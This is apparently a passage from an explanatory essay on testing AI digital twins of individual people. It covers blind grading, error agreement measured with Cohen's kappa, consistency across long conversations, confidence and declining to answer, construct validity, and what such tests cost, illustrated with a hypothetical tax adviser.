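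The main difficulty is that style can reveal the author. Zhang and Ma compared people's writing in English and Chinese with that of their digital twins. The people named more people, places and organisations than the twins did, and their responses varied more in length. Giving the twins more information about the person didn't close the gap in names. An experienced grader could probably learn to spot such differences without trying.

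One remedy is to reduce each answer to its substance before grading. For Calder's client, that might be "claim allowed, £6 a week, because the employer has no office". This hides the style quite well, but it also removes any skill in explaining the rule or calming an anxious client. The tester could have different graders mark those skills separately.

Some professional questions have no agreed answer. Two good advisers may disagree about whether a doubtful expense is worth claiming, and a grader will tend to favour the answer closer to their own. Having two graders mark every answer at least shows how often they disagree. Blind marking also can't show whether a correct answer came from simulating the person or from what the base model already knew, so the base model's own answers should be among those marked.

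### Whether the errors match

Two people can get the same score while making completely different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a way to compare mistakes question by question, originally for people and image-recognition systems. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Kappa is 0 when agreement equals the expected agreement and 1 when agreement is perfect.

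Suppose a person and a simulation each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 36 questions (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong on 16 (0.4 × 0.4). They agree 52 times, and kappa is 0. If they instead share 32 of their 40 errors, each makes 8 errors that the other doesn't, and both get the remaining 52 questions right. They then agree 84 times, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.67.

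The table adds a base model that gets 90 right.

| Compared with the person | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, independent errors | 36 | 16 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Simulation, 32 shared errors | 52 | 32 | 84 | 52 | 0.67 |
| Base model, independent errors | 54 | 4 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Base model, all 10 errors shared | 60 | 10 | 70 | 58 | 0.29 |

The base model agrees with the person 58 times even if its errors are unrelated to the person's. A simulation with the person's exact score agrees only 52 times, so raw agreement is a poor guide to resemblance.

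Correct answers alone prove very little. Since the base model gets only 10 questions wrong, it must also be right on at least 50 of the 60 that the simulation gets right. The simulation may not have needed the person's records to answer those 50.

The shared mistakes are much better evidence, because at least 22 of the 32 must be on questions that the base model answers correctly. Telling the model to act less knowledgeable could also produce errors, but they would overlap this much with the person's only if everyone found the same questions hard. A tester should therefore calculate kappa between the simulation and other people with similar scores. If kappa is 0.6 with them too, the simulation has learned which questions are difficult rather than what this person gets wrong.

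Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for two parties with equal scores as the share of questions on which one would have to copy whether the other was right or wrong, while answering the rest independently. The simulation with 32 shared errors behaves as if it copied the person in this way on two thirds of the questions.

When the scores differ, the maximum kappa is lower. A simulation that gets 90% right can't exceed 0.29 with a person who gets 60% right. Kappa is 0 if one of them gets everything right and undefined if both do. The measure therefore suits simulated students better than simulated experts, unless the tester can find questions so hard that the expert gets a fair number wrong.

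The test also needs many questions. With 100 questions, the kappa of 0.67 has a rough 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82, which is clearly above 0 but too wide to show which of two decent simulations is better. Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions. They recommend at least 1,000, with scores of around 75% and no higher than 90%. That many questions is practical for labelling photographs, but an adviser who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 tax questions would need about 83 hours.

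Kappa also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If the correct figure is £6 a week, a person who says £4 and a simulation that says £60 count as agreeing. Testers should count how many of the shared errors are the same mistake. They should also shuffle the questions separately for each participant, as *Beyond accuracy* advises. People make more errors when they tire, so two participants who get the questions in the same order can miss the same ones just because they tired at the same point.

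### Long conversations

A simulation that answers isolated questions well may still contradict itself later. Xu and colleagues found that simulated pupils usually departed from their profiles more often in conversation. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes a test modelled on police interrogation. It starts with ten questions about topics such as age, work and family, followed by 40 that each build on earlier answers. Software searches the web to check factual claims, such as that a course exists at the university where the simulation says it teaches. Finally, it repeats the first ten questions.

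Researchers tested eight groups of ten simulations, including public figures on the Character.ai platform and twins built from Toubia and colleagues' survey, along with 63 real people. No group matched the real people on a combined score for avoiding contradictions, getting outside facts right and repeating earlier answers. The two lowest-scoring groups used fine-tuned models, while the three best worked from prompts or retrieved records.

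A simulation can be consistent, however, without being accurate about the person. Even for public figures, Kim and colleagues didn't check the simulation's biographical claims against the facts of the person's life, so a simulation could invent a daughter and lose no marks as long as it described her the same way every time.

The scoring also discourages honesty about gaps in the records. The score for internal consistency combines the share of questions the simulation answers with the share of answers that don't contradict earlier ones, using the harmonic mean:

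score = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

Suppose one simulation declines 40% of the questions because its records don't cover them, and never contradicts itself. It scores 2 × 0.6 × 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.75. Another answers everything, contradicts itself in a fifth of its answers, and scores 0.89. Kim and colleagues use this rule because a simulation could otherwise score perfectly by refusing to talk, but for a simulated adviser it rewards the more dangerous behaviour.

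A conversation tests competence better if the client changes one fact at a time. After the simulated Calder allows a claim, the client could mention that the employer does have an office, then that it is closed on Fridays, then that the client has bought a new desk. A simulation with real command of the rule should change its answer when a new fact affects the claim and keep it when one doesn't, even if the client sounds disappointed. The real Calder has to answer the same questions, because she might get some wrong.

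### Confidence and declining to answer

If a simulation reports 80% confidence in a set of answers, about 80% of them should be right. Before checking this, the tester has to decide whether "right" means true or matching what the person would say. A simulation might be 95% sure that the tax relief has ended, which is well founded as a statement of law but badly wrong as a prediction of what Calder would say.

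The tester also needs to check that the simulation gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, which calibration of this kind doesn't guarantee. A simulation that gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) used a model's confidence to decide which survey questions it should answer in a person's place. The study built digital twins of crowd workers, who complete online surveys for pay. A twin answered a question only if the model gave its chosen rating a probability above 75%, and otherwise passed the question to the worker. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and missed the workers' own answers by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

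Always choosing 4 would miss by about 1.7 points on average if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. It would be more useful to compare the accuracy of the twins' answers with that of their hidden predictions for the questions they passed on. If the hidden predictions were no less accurate, the threshold saved the workers some effort but didn't pick out the answers that were safe to automate.

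To test whether a simulation declines to answer when the records don't contain the answer, the tester can withhold some of the records. For Calder, this could mean removing every letter to one client before building the simulation, then asking about that client's affairs. Because the tester knows what the missing letters contain, they can tell a lucky inference from an invention. The test should include an equal number of questions the simulation can answer from the remaining letters, since otherwise a simulation that declined everything would get full marks.

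A simulation's statement that it doesn't know something isn't reliable either. Lee and colleagues showed this with generic personas, using pairs of obscure real items, including food supplements and brands, and invented ones with similar names, such as "psyllium husk" and "psyllyer humb". They told each persona that it had never heard of the item. They then asked two models 96 questions each about 24 of the real items, and the personas never claimed to know one. Yet across five models, personas rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than their invented counterparts.

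For items with a bad reputation, the average difference between real and invented items was close to zero because two opposite effects cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at the average would have found no leak. Personas rated real items 0.36 points lower than invented ones on scales about a documented hazard, and 0.44 points higher on scales about a company or organisation.

Without human ratings, this method can't show how large the distortion is. People might also prefer a real name to an invented one, perhaps because it sounds more natural. The invented names carried some information too. When the model had no persona, those modelled on well-regarded items scored 0.79 points higher than those modelled on badly regarded ones. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test how a simulation uses a fact as well as whether it can recall it.

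### Whether the same processes produce the answers

A simulation may give the same answers as a person for different reasons, and then fail when the questions change. Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as caution or extraversion. They call such a thing a construct, and say a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to.

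Zhang and Ma apply two parts of this idea to digital twins. Construct representation is whether the same processes produce the answers in twins as in people. Nomothetic span is whether the twins' scores relate to other measures as people's scores do. For instance, if extraverted people tend to report more friends, twins with high extraversion scores should too. A set of twins could get everyone's average extraversion right but lack that relationship, which would make them useless for studying what extraversion goes with.

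In the study's main test of judgment, AI twins of Toubia and colleagues' participants, run on six different models, completed the 17 repeated tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. But correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 for individual questions, and on about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

The twins also reproduced only some of the biases in human judgment. Of the 16 effects in the human sample, five of the models reproduced between 5 and 7, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. In one task, the best strategy was to choose the more common outcome every time. About 30% of the people did this, but all of the twins did. The spread suggests that the number of missing biases depends heavily on the model, so a newer one might do much better or worse.

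More relevant records helped with personality. Zhang and Ma gave twins different amounts of information, then had them complete a questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and openness. Twins did best with the full record, but they did nearly as well with only the answers most closely related to the traits. They did much worse with only demographic facts. Fuller records also brought the relationships between traits and other measures closer to those in people.

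The questionnaires still didn't work the same way for twins as for people. Each question should contribute to its trait to about the same degree in both groups. On one personality questionnaire, no model met that standard under any condition, and more than half of the questions contributed differently. On another, fewer than half contributed differently. The same openness score could therefore reflect different mixtures of answers in a person and a twin, so comparing the two scores directly might mean comparing different things.

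Zhang and Ma also used surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic to test whether twins respond to the period they are set in. The models usually recognised the date and events described in the prompt, but changing these details made little difference to how well most models predicted people's answers. This seriously limits the twins' use for studying how opinions changed during a crisis.

They conclude that twins are most defensible for broad patterns and people's overall profiles, particularly when the records are relevant to the subject, and least defensible for fine differences between questions, realistic human error or change over time. That conclusion seems fair, but the evidence about processes is indirect because it consists entirely of patterns in the answers. For example, a twin that gives 54 as the number of African countries has probably retrieved a fact, but a person who knows the number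 would do the same.

The study by Gu and colleagues comes closer to testing how a particular person thinks. Three doctoral students judged the models' attempts to approach new problems as specific researchers would. Working from each researcher's earlier topics, the larger Qwen model transferred the researcher's pattern of thinking in none of 100 cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in 2%. About half the attempts just imitated the earlier research. The students agreed with one another only moderately (0.43, where 1 is perfect), and a published introduction is a polished account of someone's thinking. Even so, the result is strong evidence that these models had not learned how the researchers think.

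Checking relationships between measures requires many people, so nobody can do it for Calder alone. For a single expert, the nearest substitute is to change one fact at a time and see whether the simulation's answers change where the expert's do.

### Choosing tests for a purpose, and what they cost

| Use | Most useful tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Survey research | New questions; empty and demographics-only personas; relationships between measures | A fresh sample of people |
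| Expert advice | New cases; blind grading; another expert's records; questions the records can't answer | Experts' time |
| Delegated decisions | A trial alongside the person; confidence; long conversations | The person keeps doing the work during the trial |

For survey research, 1,000 people would have to spend roughly 2,400 hours in total to provide records like those Peng and colleagues used. The computing is cheaper, and using summaries instead of full records shortens the text by about 90%.

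The fresh sample has to be fairly large to test how well the twins predict individuals. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.2 on one question has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.33. But 200 answers are also enough for a standard statistical method to match the twins' accuracy, as Peng and colleagues found. Validating twins therefore makes little sense for a single question, but it can be worthwhile if the researcher will go on to ask many similar questions without collecting a new sample for each.

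Digital twins can be useful in surveys without closely resembling people. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) describes a method that corrects twins' answers afterwards, using real people's answers to other questions. It relies on the relationships between questions, which can remain intact even when the twins' answers are biased. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* likewise argues for judging twins by how much they improve an estimate. For comparisons between political parties, richer personas didn't consistently bring the twins closer to people, and no type of persona was best for every model. A researcher would have to test the correction on the specific comparison they want to make.

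A simulation that gives expert advice need not match the expert's errors, but it should beat the base model. If Calder spends 15 minutes on each of 100 new cases, and two other advisers each spend five minutes marking every answer from her, the simulation and the base model, the test takes 25 hours of her time and 50 hours of theirs. Adding a version with another adviser's letters takes nearly 17 more hours of marking. This is a lot for a hobby project, but not for a company that plans to sell her advice to thousands of clients. A tester with time for only one comparison should choose the one between the simulation and the base model, because if the two do equally well, clients gain nothing from Calder's letters except her manner.

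The most direct test for delegated decisions is to have the simulation draft decisions for a few weeks while the person makes the real ones without seeing the drafts. Someone then reviews the disagreements, some of which will turn out to be the person's mistakes. The simulation's confidence matters more here than in the other uses because it determines which decisions go back to the person.

Such a trial can find common mistakes but is likely to miss rare ones. If the simulation makes no serious mistake in 300 decisions, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1%, by the usual statistical standard. At 50 emails a day, a 1% rate would mean one serious mistake every two days. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 decisions without a serious mistake, or 60 working days. No practical trial is long enough for rare decisions with large consequences, such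 as signing a contract, so the person being simulated has to keep approving them.
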